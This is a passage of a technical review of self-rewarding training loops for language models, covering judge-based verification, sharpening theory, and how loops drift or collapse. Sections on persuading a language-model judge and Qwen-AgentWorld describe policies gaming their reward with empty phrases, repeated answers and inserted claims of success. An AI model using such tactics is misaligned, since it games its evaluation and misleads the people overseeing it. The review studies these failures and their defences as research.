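1. The verifier writes several independent analyses.
2. The meta-verifier checks each reported fault several times, and the majority decides whether it is real.
3. If enough analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score.
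4. If no analysis finds a real fault, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are left out.

If one analysis has a 20 percent chance of finding a subtle fault in a proof, eight independent analyses have an 83 percent chance of finding it at least once. If the verifier can't recognize that kind of fault at all, repetition doesn't help, and the faulty proof gets full marks and becomes a misleading training example.

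In the last two training iterations, these automatic labels replaced the experts entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they don't give figures or say how many proofs the experts had scored earlier. The loop ran without new human labels only after earlier training had used expert labels for both scoring proofs and checking criticisms.

The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Experts graded the proofs, so these results don't depend on the model's own verifier. Shao and colleagues give no results for a version without the automatic labels, so we can't tell how much those labels contributed.

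*Verifine* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA and several universities, trains models to reason about driving and robot navigation. It keeps people in the loop for longer than DeepSeekMath-V2, which replaced expert labels with more computation. When the policy stops improving and the judge seems to have reached its limit, people review difficult cases and help revise the judge's criteria. After three versions of the judge, the policy's reasoning score for driving had risen from 60.6 to 71.6, as measured by a separate judge that uses human-written references.

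### Does judging skill carry over to open-ended tasks?

Kimi K2's loop relies on a judge getting better at open-ended tasks by practising on checkable ones. SPARK offers the best evidence for this, because all its judging tasks came from mathematics but one of its benchmarks, VL-RewardBench, covers many subjects. The vision-language model's score on that benchmark rose from 47.7 to 62.7. A model trained only to answer scored 51.5, so most of the gain came from SPARK's additional training. SPARK's lead over that model was 11.2 points on the whole benchmark but only 3.0 on its mathematics questions, so the improvement wasn't confined to mathematics.

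Part of this gain may come from learning how to compare two answers and state a choice. On VL-RewardBench, the model has to pick the better of two answers, and the untrained model scored slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Learning the format would raise scores on any subject without making the model a better judge of writing or advice.

URPO tests whether learning to solve checkable problems improves judging. When the model was trained without preference data, its RewardBench average rose only 5.2 points above the untrained model's. Its score for difficult chat comparisons went from 46.6 to 48.9, and its safety score fell from 65.8 to 61.4. This model learned only to answer the checkable problems, while SPARK's also learns to judge answers to them, so the result doesn't rule out that judging practice transfers.

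Lu and colleagues also argue that reasoning problems improve a judge that is trained on preference data. Their model trained on both kinds of data scored 85.2, compared with 83.6 for a reward model trained on preferences alone. But a version trained on preference data and open-ended prompts, without reasoning problems, scored 84.7. The reasoning problems may have added 0.5 points, but the other 1.1 points of improvement must have another explanation.

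Skills don't always transfer, even within mathematics. Shao and colleagues report that models trained to reach correct final answers often accept proofs with obvious errors. Checking an answer against a known result doesn't require following the argument, so the researchers had to train proof checking separately.

Checkable tasks may still teach a judge to notice factual and logical errors, which also matter in essays and advice. These tasks provide few examples of poor tone or unhelpful advice, and for those Kimi K2 relies on preference data and written criteria. A more direct test would update one copy of a judge on checkable tasks, leave another unchanged, and use each to train a separate policy on open-ended prompts. People could then compare the two policies' answers. None of these papers reports such an experiment.

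## What theory says about improvement without new labels

If one model writes the answers and grades them, every training label comes from something the model already contains. Processing data can't add information about its source, a basic result in information theory called the data-processing inequality, so it is puzzling that training on these labels can improve the model at all.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, suggest that a model contains knowledge that rarely appears in its answers. Judging an answer can take much less work than producing one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. If a model can identify its better answers, training on them can make it produce such answers more often. This training makes the model's existing knowledge easier to use without adding information.

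### How choosing between two answers raises accuracy

Suppose a model has a 40 percent chance of answering any question correctly, and it writes two independent answers. Both are right 16 percent of the time, both are wrong 36 percent of the time, and the remaining 48 percent of pairs are mixed. The judge's choice affects accuracy only in the mixed pairs. If it picks the right answer in 70 percent of them, the accuracy of the selected answers is

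$$0.16 + 0.48 \times 0.7 = 0.496.$$

Training on the selected answers could therefore raise accuracy from 40 to almost 50 percent. If the judge is right in only half of the mixed pairs, accuracy would stay at 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. If it is right in only 30 percent of them, accuracy would fall to about 30 percent.

In general, if $p$ is the model's accuracy and $q$ is the judge's accuracy on mixed pairs, selection adds $p(1-p)(2q-1)$ to accuracy. Selection therefore helps if the judge is better than chance and the model's answers to the same question vary between right and wrong. A model that always gets the same 40 percent of questions right and the rest wrong produces no mixed pairs, so even a perfect judge can't improve its accuracy.

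If training reproduced the selected accuracy exactly and the judge stayed at 70 percent, later rounds would reach 59.6 and then 69.2 percent and eventually approach 100. Real loops level off much sooner because mixed pairs become rarer, the judge gets worse at the ones that remain, or training fails to reproduce the selected answers.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the gain from selection the *generation-verification gap*. For a model $f$ and a judge $g$, it is

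$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f),$$

where $J$ is the true average quality of the answers and $f_g$ stands for $f$'s answers after $g$ has filtered or reweighted them. The gap in the example is 9.6 points. The *relative gap* divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement, here 9.6 out of 60 points, or 16 percent. Computing either gap requires known correct answers, so a loop without labels cannot measure its own.

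Song and colleagues measured the gap for models that had not yet trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged them itself. These are results for the Qwen-2 family on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and on small four-by-four sudokus:

| Model size | Accuracy on facts | Gap on facts | Accuracy on sudoku | Gap on sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
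| 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

Selection produced almost no gain on factual questions at any model size, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. This may be one reason Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model did not improve on the same benchmark. On sudoku, selection nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy, but the smaller models couldn't check solutions reliably enough to benefit, even though sudoku solutions are easy to check in principle.

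For mathematics, the relative gap grew with the model's pretraining compute, at least when the judge reasoned in writing before scoring. When Song and colleagues paired different models as writer and judge, a stronger judge increased the gap, while a stronger writer reduced it because its mistakes were harder to spot. A frozen judge may therefore become less useful as the policy improves, even if the policy never learns to exploit it.

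When they repeated the process on school mathematics with four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it lasted no longer in the larger models. Part of the first round's improvement in the two smaller models came from learning the required answer format, not from better judging.

The answers also became less varied. A correct answer became more likely to appear among a few attempts but less likely to appear among many. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge failed to recognize some rare correct answers. Training would then make those answers rarer, giving later rounds fewer chances to select them.

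### Sharpening and its ceiling

Huang and colleagues describe self-improvement as *sharpening*, in which training concentrates a model's probability on the answers it already scores highly. The model can produce this score in any way. Their proofs use the log-probability that the initial model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ assigns to a complete answer.

A model doesn't necessarily write its most probable answer, even when it picks the most likely next word at every step. Suppose 60 percent of its answers to the question about the sticking door begin with "Humidity", with three equally likely continuations. The other 40 percent begin with "Wood" and are all identical. Picking the most likely first word leads to an answer with a 20 percent probability and misses the one with 40 percent. Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable one can be extremely hard.

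With this rating as the reward, the best solution to the usual RLHF objective is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

The smaller the KL penalty weight $\beta$, the more strongly training favours answers that were already likely. With three possible answers, the probabilities change like this:

| Answer | Initial model | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
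| A | 40.0% | 46.4% | 62.2% |
| B | 35.0% | 35.5% | 31.9% |
| C | 25.0% | 18.1% | 5.9% |

Accuracy rises towards 100 percent if A is correct, but if B is correct it rises slightly and then falls towards zero. So sharpening can produce an early gain and then a decline, even though the ratings never change.

The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- **Coverage:** The initial model must write its top-rated answer often enough for sampling to find it. Huang and colleagues measure this by the average of one divided by that answer's probability. If the probability is 1 percent on every prompt, the value is 100.
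- **Capacity:** The model in training must be able to represent the sharpened distribution.
- **Margin:** For the reinforcement learning version, the top answer must be clearly more probable than the next one.

In the worst case, any method that only samples from the initial model and reads off the probabilities of those samples provably needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to the coverage value. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes avoid this limit.

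None of these assumptions requires the top-rated answer to be correct. A perfectly sharpened model always gives its top-rated answer, so its accuracy equals the share of prompts on which that answer is right. That share is the ceiling on accuracy from sharpening, and a better way of rating answers would raise it. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, 50 attempts almost always included a correct answer, but the most probable attempt was often wrong. GPT-3.5, for example, gave higher probability to short answers that skipped the reasoning.

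Training Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on the most probable of 50 answers raised its accuracy by 19 percent on the MATH benchmark and 2 percent on GSM8K. These are relative gains over picking the most likely word at each step. They come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they may overstate what a loop could achieve without labels to choose that checkpoint.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, extend the argument to loops that reward the most common answer among several attempts. They prove that the policy ends up always giving the initial majority answer if that majority never changes and every update makes it more probable. In a related test, they trained a model on 25 mathematics problems one at a time, rewarding confident answers. Training changed the model's default answer from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, on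 only three of the problems.

The ceiling is less strict when training on one problem affects others. The proofs treat each prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. He et al. also trained on six problems whose most highly rewarded answers were mostly wrong, again one at a time, and the model still learned to solve two other problems. Both were favourable cases, since training on them directly had also corrected them.

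### What *Why Self-Rewarding Works* proves

In Huang and colleagues' theory, the initial model supplies the ratings throughout. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* studies a loop that recalculates them after each round, with $\log \pi_t(y\mid x)$ as the reward in round $t$. If $y_t^*$ is the current model's most probable answer, the *policy condition number* is

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*\mid x)}\right].$$

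This is the same coverage measure, recalculated for each version of the model. A high value means the model spreads its probability over many answers.

The paper first proves a limit on a single round. For some difficult problems, any method that uses $n$ samples leaves the new model's top answer with a probability of at most one half on a share of prompts of at least roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

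where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose from. The threshold is one half because above it, picking the likeliest word at each step always finds the top answer. Leaving out constants and the logarithm, $\kappa_0 = 100$ and 10,000 samples give a failure rate of about 10 percent. With only 100 samples, a single round may fail on a large share of prompts.

After $T$ rounds, the share of prompts on which the top answer has a probability of at most $1-\delta$ is no more than roughly

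$$\frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that any version of the model gives to its top answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ measures that answer's smallest lead over the runner-up. More samples per round reduce the whole bound. Only $B_T$ contains $\kappa_0$, and $B_T$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The paper concludes that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model.

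Suppose the initial model gives its top answer a probability of 1 percent on every prompt, and this never falls in later rounds. Then $\kappa_0$ is 100 and $c$ is 0.01. With 10,000 samples per round, the permanent term $A$ and the starting-model term $B_T$ are:

| Rounds | Permanent term | Starting-model term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 |
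| 5 | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 |

The starting-model term fades quickly, but the sum only halves, which is the most that extra rounds can reduce the bound. Because $c$ also covers the initial model, $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, so the fading term is never larger than the permanent one. A poor starting model also lowers $c$, which makes the permanent term larger. The theorem therefore supports the paper's conclusion much less than the exponential decay suggests.

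The theorem also assumes that the model's confidence in its most likely answer, and that answer's lead over the runner-up, stay above fixed minimums in every round, which rules out some kinds of instability. More importantly, the guarantee is about the model's confidence in that answer, not whether the answer is correct. A model that always answers 2 to 3(x − 2) = 12 would fully satisfy the guarantee on that problem, even though the correct answer is 6.

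### What carries over to other judges

Yuan and colleagues' model scores an answer by writing a grade rather than by using the answer's log-probability, so it may give a high grade to an answer it would rarely produce. DICE's implicit reward differs from both measures because it compares an answer's probability under two versions of the model.

The argument about mixed pairs still applies to all these judges, because it only requires the judge to beat chance. The ceiling also applies in a general form. Huang and colleagues note that a prompted grade can serve as the rating in their definition of sharpening. Ideal training on a fixed judge would then produce the answers that the judge rates highest, whether or not they are right. If the judge changes along with the policy, the ceiling can rise or fall.

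The numerical guarantees don't carry over to a written grade or a separate reward model, because the bound over several rounds relies on the policy and the reward being the same probability distribution. Mutual-Taught has its own convergence theorem, with different assumptions. A separate reward model may also contain preferences that the policy lacks, so the responses that the policy initially gives the highest probability don't limit how much it can improve.

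He and colleagues leave general self-rewarding methods out of their analysis, but one of their experiments suggests that how a model judges its own answers matters. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Rewarding the model's own written checks worked much better than rewarding its confidence. The accuracy of these rewards dipped as the policy began to exploit the checks, then recovered. An instruction-trained model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just above 60 percent to more than 80 percent. A model of the same size without instruction training succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. Arithmetic is unusually easy to check, so these results are weak evidence that the method would work for grading essays or advice.

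### Does the loop still produce anything to learn?

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that in addition to better judging, a loop needs to generate data the model can still learn from. They think the amount of this *learnable information* must grow from round to round.

Their definition depends on the learner's size and computing budget. Among the models $P$ within that budget, they look for the one that minimizes

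$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the model's description and the second term is the part of the data $X$ that it still can't predict. The length of the best model's description, called *epiplexity*, measures the learnable structure. A thousand copies of one easy sum contain little structure, and random digits contain none that helps to predict further digits. Useful training data lies between these extremes.

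Limits on computing power offer another explanation for how a model can improve without new information. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. Similarly, a model can use little computation to generate problems that it would struggle to solve. Practising on them can help a learner with limited computing power use information that it already had in principle but couldn't reach.

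Liu and colleagues estimate epiplexity by adding up how much a model's loss on each piece of text falls between first seeing the text and the end of training. If the loss on one word falls from 3 bits to 1, that word contributes 2 bits. They applied this to a loop in which a model writes and solves its own coding tasks. Tasks that asked for a program to fit given inputs and outputs produced more learnable information than tasks that asked for a program's output. Over repeated rounds, the estimate fluctuated sharply instead of rising, the solver got worse, and the tasks became less varied.

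This fits Liu and colleagues' argument but doesn't establish the "only" in the paper's title. They do not show a loop in which learnable information keeps rising and improvement lasts. It is also unclear why the amount has to grow, since a model could keep improving on a steady amount if what it learned was useful. They acknowledge that some learnable structure is irrelevant to the task, and that their measure is new and not yet widely tested.

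The proposals are to improve the judge and task writer as the solver improves, give the model more parameters or thinking time, and have it search for outside documents. Outside documents would add new information to the training loop even if no person labelled them, which would relax the condition that made improvement puzzling.

### When gains should level off

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to predict the whole course of training. Let $U_s$ be the model's average uncertainty about a single answer, and $U_v$ its uncertainty about the answer it selects from several. Lower values are better. They assume that both improve at rates set by the gap between them:

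$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx k(U_s-U_v)-b.$$

The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$, $k$ and $b$ are fitted to the data, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the gap narrows and both values approach a plateau exponentially. Suppose the solver starts at 10 and the judge at 8, with $\alpha = 3$, $\beta = 1$ and $b = 0$. The solver improves three times as fast as the judge, so both approach 7. The solver ends up better than the judge was at the start because the judge improved too.

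The curves fitted the measured uncertainty well over ten passes through the training questions. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on those questions rose from 30.3 to 45.1 percent on MATH and from 73.4 to 88.5 percent on GSM8K. Sun and colleagues chose the equations to describe the pattern and did not derive them from how networks learn. Many other curves that flatten out would fit ten points about as well.

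They also replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. The average change in final accuracy ranged from −0.8 to +3.4 points across models and datasets. The timing of the replacements made little difference. In this theory, outside data raises the plateau only if it is better than what the model would have selected itself.

Some loops slow down in roughly this way, as Qwen-2.5-7B did in Zhu and colleagues' self-rewarding experiment. Mutual-Taught's longer run also slowed at first. Fitting an exponential curve to its first three gains would give a fourth gain of about 2 points, but its score fell by 4.6 points. Sun and colleagues model uncertainty rather than benchmark scores, but their equations could not produce such a reversal because they assume that neither the solver nor the judge ever gets worse.

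## How these loops drift, get exploited or collapse

Several of these loops got worse after a few rounds instead of levelling off. This can happen in three ways. In *exploitation*, the policy learns to write answers that the judge overrates, such as answers that include an apology. In *drift*, the judge's standard changes, as when Meta-Rewarding's judge began giving almost every answer nearly full marks. In *false agreement*, the policy and the judge agree on the same wrong answer and reinforce each other's mistake.

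The reward can rise in all of these cases, so a rising reward doesn't show that anything is wrong. Other tests do:

| Failure | What happens to the reward | How to detect the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Rises as the policy finds what the judge overrates | Have a different judge score the new answers |
| Drift | Can change even if the answers don't | Have old and new versions of the judge score the same answers |
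| False agreement | Rises towards its maximum | Compare the answers with labels from outside the loop |

Exploitation can also lead to drift. If the judge trains on answers that exploited its errors, it starts to favour similar answers, and the policy and judge may end up agreeing that bad answers are good.

### How a small bias takes over

Suppose a model is asked to solve 3(x − 2) = 12 and answers 2, which is wrong, in 55 percent of attempts and 6, which is correct, in the rest. In each round it writes two answers, the judge picks one, and training makes the model's answers match the judge's picks. The judge makes the same mistake as the model, and when the two answers differ, it picks 2 with the same probability that the model currently writes 2.

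In the first round, both answers are 2 in 30.25 percent of pairs, and the answers differ in 49.5 percent. The judge picks 2 in 55 percent of the mixed pairs, so the share of wrong answers rises to 0.3025 + 0.495 × 0.55, or 57.5 percent. If $p$ is the current share of wrong answers, the next share is

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,p = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

This is also the probability that most of three attempts are wrong, so training on the majority vote of three answers would have the same effect. The last row of the table shows what happens with a frozen judge, which picks 2 in 55 percent of mixed pairs in every round:

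| | Start | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 6 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, judge changes with the policy | 55.0% | 61.1% | 73.7% | 92.3% | 99.9% |
| Chance that two such answers agree | 50.5% | 52.5% | 61.3% | 85.7% | 99.8% |
| Wrong answers, frozen judge | 55.0% | 59.9% | 64.7% | 69.2% | 73.3% |

The frozen judge also pushes the model towards the wrong answer, but more slowly, because its error rate stays the same. If the correct answer, 6, had started with 55 percent instead, agreement would have risen in exactly the same way while accuracy approached 100 percent. We therefore can't tell from agreement alone whether training has succeeded or failed.

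### Persuading a language-model judge

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had a language model read each solution and answer the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Yes". In their main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base used its current parameters to judge its own solutions to GSM8K problems, and was trained on the rewards with a variant of GRPO. Accuracy rose from about 30 to more than 90 percent, almost as quickly as when training used known answers.

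When Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or including phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". They suggest that the policy had learned to exploit the judge's tendency to agree.

Accuracy also peaked and then declined when frozen copies of two other models, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, judged the solutions, so the judge doesn't have to change for this to happen. In the self-judging run, the judge's parameters changed along with the policy's, so drift may have contributed too. Having the original model score the late solutions would help show whether it did. In a shorter comparison, self-judging and judging by a frozen copy of Qwen3 led to similar accuracy.

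Rentschler and Roberts averaged the rewards from four judges: the model itself and three frozen models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found empty phrases that most of the judges accepted.

The same kind of exploitation occurs in larger systems. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained models to predict what a terminal, website or phone would show after an action, and a language model graded the predictions. The policy learned to insert claims of success into its predictions and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. In response, the researchers passed only the predicted output to the judge, told it to require exact matches where only one output was possible, and mixed its scores with program checks in a ratio of nine to one. They report no figures for how much each measure helped. The training also used recordings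 of real systems, so the loop had outside labels.

### When a vote replaces the judge

Many recent experiments on collapse use no trained judge. In some, the model answers a question several times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Others reward the model for being confident. A majority vote is not biased toward apologies or long answers in a way the policy could exploit, but it changes whenever the policy does, which makes it a good setting for studying agreement on wrong answers. The results apply best to self-rewarding models that judge and answer with the same mistaken beliefs. They apply less well to a separate reward model, which may disagree with the policy, or to essays, where no two answers are identical.

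In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong labels cause the collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics, using majority votes as labels, and performance improved briefly and then fell quickly. When they used the known answers to remove every question whose majority vote was wrong, training stayed stable. Without this filtering, the votes started to become less accurate before performance dropped sharply, as in the numerical example above.

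*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces the collapse to the use of a single view of each question. In one example, the question asks for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model trained on votes correctly works out 109 + 33 = 142, but then gives 0 as its final answer. A model that answers 0 to every question gets the full reward because its answers always match the vote.

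They tried two ways of adding a second view:

- Another model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases each question. The majority answer to the rephrased question becomes the label for answers to the original, and the reverse.
- A slowly changing copy of the policy, called the teacher, supplies the votes. Each update mixes a little of the current policy into the teacher.

The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base on two benchmarks after training on either of two question sets, MATH and the larger DAPO-14k:

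| Source of the labels | MATH500, after MATH | GSM8K, after MATH | MATH500, after DAPO | GSM8K, after DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.2% | 26.2% | 71.2% | 26.2% |
| Majority vote | 77.4% | 90.1% | 73.4% | 64.1% |
| Rephrased questions | 78.8% | 91.3% | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Slow teacher | 78.0% | 88.9% | 77.8% | 91.9% |
| Both | 78.6% | 90.8% | 79.2% | 90.5% |
| Known answers | 78.6% | 89.8% | 83.6% | 85.1% |

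The untrained model's low GSM8K score is probably mostly a formatting problem, because the same model solves 71 percent of the harder MATH500 questions. So the large early gains on GSM8K, including those in Rentschler and Roberts' experiment, are weak evidence of better reasoning.

Rephrasing kept training stable on MATH, but the model still collapsed on DAPO-14k. A model can make the same mistake on both wordings of a question. If it mishandles the brackets in 3(x − 2) = 12, it may well do the same when the problem is about apples. Zhang and colleagues also trained the larger Qwen3-8B-Base on both wordings without exchanging the labels. It scored 80.2 percent on MATH500 and 93.5 percent on GSM8K, compared with 81.2 and 93.7 with the exchange, so the exchange added little to the final scores.

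The slow teacher remained stable on both question sets. At first, each update moves it 1 percent of the way towards the policy, so 100 updates would cover about 63 percent of a fixed difference. By the end, each update moves it only 0.01 percent of the way, and 100 updates would cover about 1 percent. The teacher is almost frozen by then, which probably explains part of its stability. Updating the teacher can still help if it changes much more slowly than the policy. With a teacher frozen from the start, label accuracy barely improved, and Qwen3-8B-Base reached 88.4 percent on GSM8K after training on DAPO-14k, compared with 94.0 percent with the slow teacher.

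### Filtering the tasks

Loops that generate their own tasks can also go wrong because the tasks are bad. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated this problem from the choice of reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base both to write short Python programs and to predict what the programs print. A filter ran each program twice and kept it only if it worked and printed the same thing both times.

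The solver's reward came either from the program's true output or from votes among 16 attempts. The task writer earned more for tasks on which the solver did badly, measured against either the true output or the output that the task writer itself had claimed. The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language in which every valid expression gives exactly one whole number. The model started at about 14 percent accuracy on Python and 53 percent on the tiny language:

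| Task writer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outputs | True outputs | On | 71% | 61% |
| True outputs | Votes | On | 67% | 63% |
| Claimed outputs | Votes | On | 67% | 60% |
| True outputs | True outputs | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Claimed outputs | True outputs | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| True outputs | Votes | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Claimed outputs | Votes | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

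With the filter, the model improved on Python even when its reward came from votes. Without it, accuracy fell almost to zero under every reward. When the reward came from votes, the solver's attempts came to agree almost completely, but nearly all of them were wrong. When it came from true outputs, the training data filled up with programs whose output varied between runs, so even a correct prediction could go unrewarded. The tiny language has no such programs, and the solver didn't collapse there as long as its reward came from true outputs.

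Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the data matters more than grounding the reward. But the filter also relies on outside information, because it runs the programs. This guarantees that a right answer exists, though it doesn't reveal that answer to the solver. Essay prompts can't be tested this way, and a language model that judged whether they were suitable would be another judge with its own biases.

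They also found that on Python, voting without the filter collapsed faster when the task writer's reward used true outputs. They argue that clean tasks make it easier for all the attempts to agree. But in the tiny language, the run with true outputs ended higher, at 38 percent compared with 18 percent, so the Python result may not generalize.

When the filter let through 5 percent of failed programs, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but its test accuracy fell only from 67.4 to 66.8 percent. When the filter let through 40 percent, accuracy on predicting outputs fell to 0.4 percent, yet an average that included other tasks was 32.9 percent, slightly above its starting value. A broad benchmark average can therefore hide a collapse on the task being trained.

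### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

The theories of sharpening treat each question separately, so they can't explain why a model would start giving the same answer to every question. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation based on shared parameters. It starts from a result by He and colleagues. According to Ding, they found that training without labels was stable with up to 128 problems and failed consistently with 512 or more.

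In Ding's simplest model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, + and −. A number $z_i$ gives the model's leaning on problem $i$, and the probability of + is $\sigma(z_i)$. This leaning has two parts:

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, while $v$ affects them all. In a language model, $v$ could stand for a general preference for short answers or for the number 0. The coupling $\lambda$ measures how strongly $v$ affects each problem.

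With votes among three attempts, the average push on a problem with probability $p$ of answering + is $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which always favours the current majority. The leanings then change at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems. The first term makes the model more certain of its present answer to each problem. It shrinks as $N$ grows, because each problem then comes up less often. The second term moves every problem in the same direction and doesn't shrink.

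If half the problems lean towards one answer and half towards the other, the shared pushes cancel at first. Random sampling soon creates a small imbalance. The votes amplify this imbalance while the model is undecided, with $p$ between about 0.21 and 0.79. Once the model is confident about each problem, the imbalance shrinks. With a larger training set, the model stays undecided for longer, so the imbalance has more time to grow.

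This leads to a critical number of problems:

$$N_c \approx \frac{\Lambda_c}{\lambda^2\,\ln\big(F^*/F(a)\big)},$$

where $a$ is the size of the initial leanings, $F^*$ is the largest value of $F$, and $\Lambda_c$ is about 2.6 in Ding's simulations. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and the model initially gives its preferred answer 62 percent of the time. Then $F^*/F(a)$ is about 1.67, and $N_c$ is roughly 510. The simulations put it at 536. Doubling the coupling would reduce it to about a quarter. In simulated runs that collapsed, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80 to 50 percent, because every problem got the same answer.

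Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to compare the sums of two sets of three digits. A version built without any shared push never collapsed, and adding the push back caused collapse. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network. However, measurements of the initial network correctly predicted whether a run would collapse in only 71 percent of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. In one setting where the theory predicted almost no risk, 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

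Ding did not test any pretrained language models, so the formula can't yet be used to choose a safe number of training questions. A shared push may apply even more directly to a trained judge. A judge biased toward apologies rewards them on almost every prompt, so the push would be present from the start rather than growing from noise, and a larger, more varied set of prompts would not remove it.

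### Keeping answers varied

Another defence is to reward variety so that the model keeps exploring less common answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how strong this reward must be for a single question. In their simplest case, training rewards each answer by the probability that another attempt matches it. It also pulls the model, with strength $c$, towards giving all $n$ possible answers equally often. There are three regimes:

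- If $c$ is below $1/n$, the model collapses onto one answer.
- If $c$ is above $n/(4(n-1))$, the model spreads its probability over many answers.
- Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting point.

With ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and about 0.28. In the middle regime, a leading answer with an initial share $M$ below one half takes over unless $c$ exceeds $M(1-M)\,n/(n-1)$. This threshold is 0.18 for a share of 20 percent and 0.27 for 40 percent, so preventing collapse takes less exploration if the exploration starts early.

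For training with votes, Hwang and Hwang add a bonus for rare answers, equal to $c$ times the negative logarithm of the answer's share of the attempts. Suppose seven of eight attempts agree. The majority reward is 1 higher for each of the seven than for the eighth, while the bonus is higher for the eighth by $c(\ln 8 - \ln(8/7)) = c\ln 7$, or about $1.95c$. The rare answer therefore gets the larger total reward if $c$ is above about 0.51.

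The bonus's effect on collapse depends on whether it is added before or after GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation. Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the most common initial answer was wrong for half of them. Without a bonus, the model collapsed onto one answer on 66 to 79 percent of the problems they could assess. A bonus with $c = 0.6$ reduced this to at most 2 percent when they added it before the division. When they added it after the division, the model still collapsed on 62 to 77 percent.

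With the bonus that prevented collapse, at least one of 32 attempts was correct on 71.0 percent of problems, compared with 56.1 percent without it. But a single attempt was correct only 36.5 percent of the time with the bonus, compared with 48.1 percent without it and 35.4 percent before training. When a separate reward model picked the best of 32 attempts, the untrained model was the most accurate at 60.3 percent, followed by 56.9 percent for the model trained with the bonus and 52.6 percent for the one trained without it.

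Hwang and Hwang prove that in their single-question model, exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their order, so it can keep the right answer available but can't turn a wrong majority into a right one. Ding found a similar limit in the small Transformer. A bonus for balanced answers stopped the model from always giving the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task.

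### Choosing where to use a few true labels

Correcting a wrong majority requires outside information, and sometimes very little is enough. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long run but showed the judge the true answer for some prompts. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge saw true answers for 10 percent of prompts and declined only slightly when it saw them for 1 percent.

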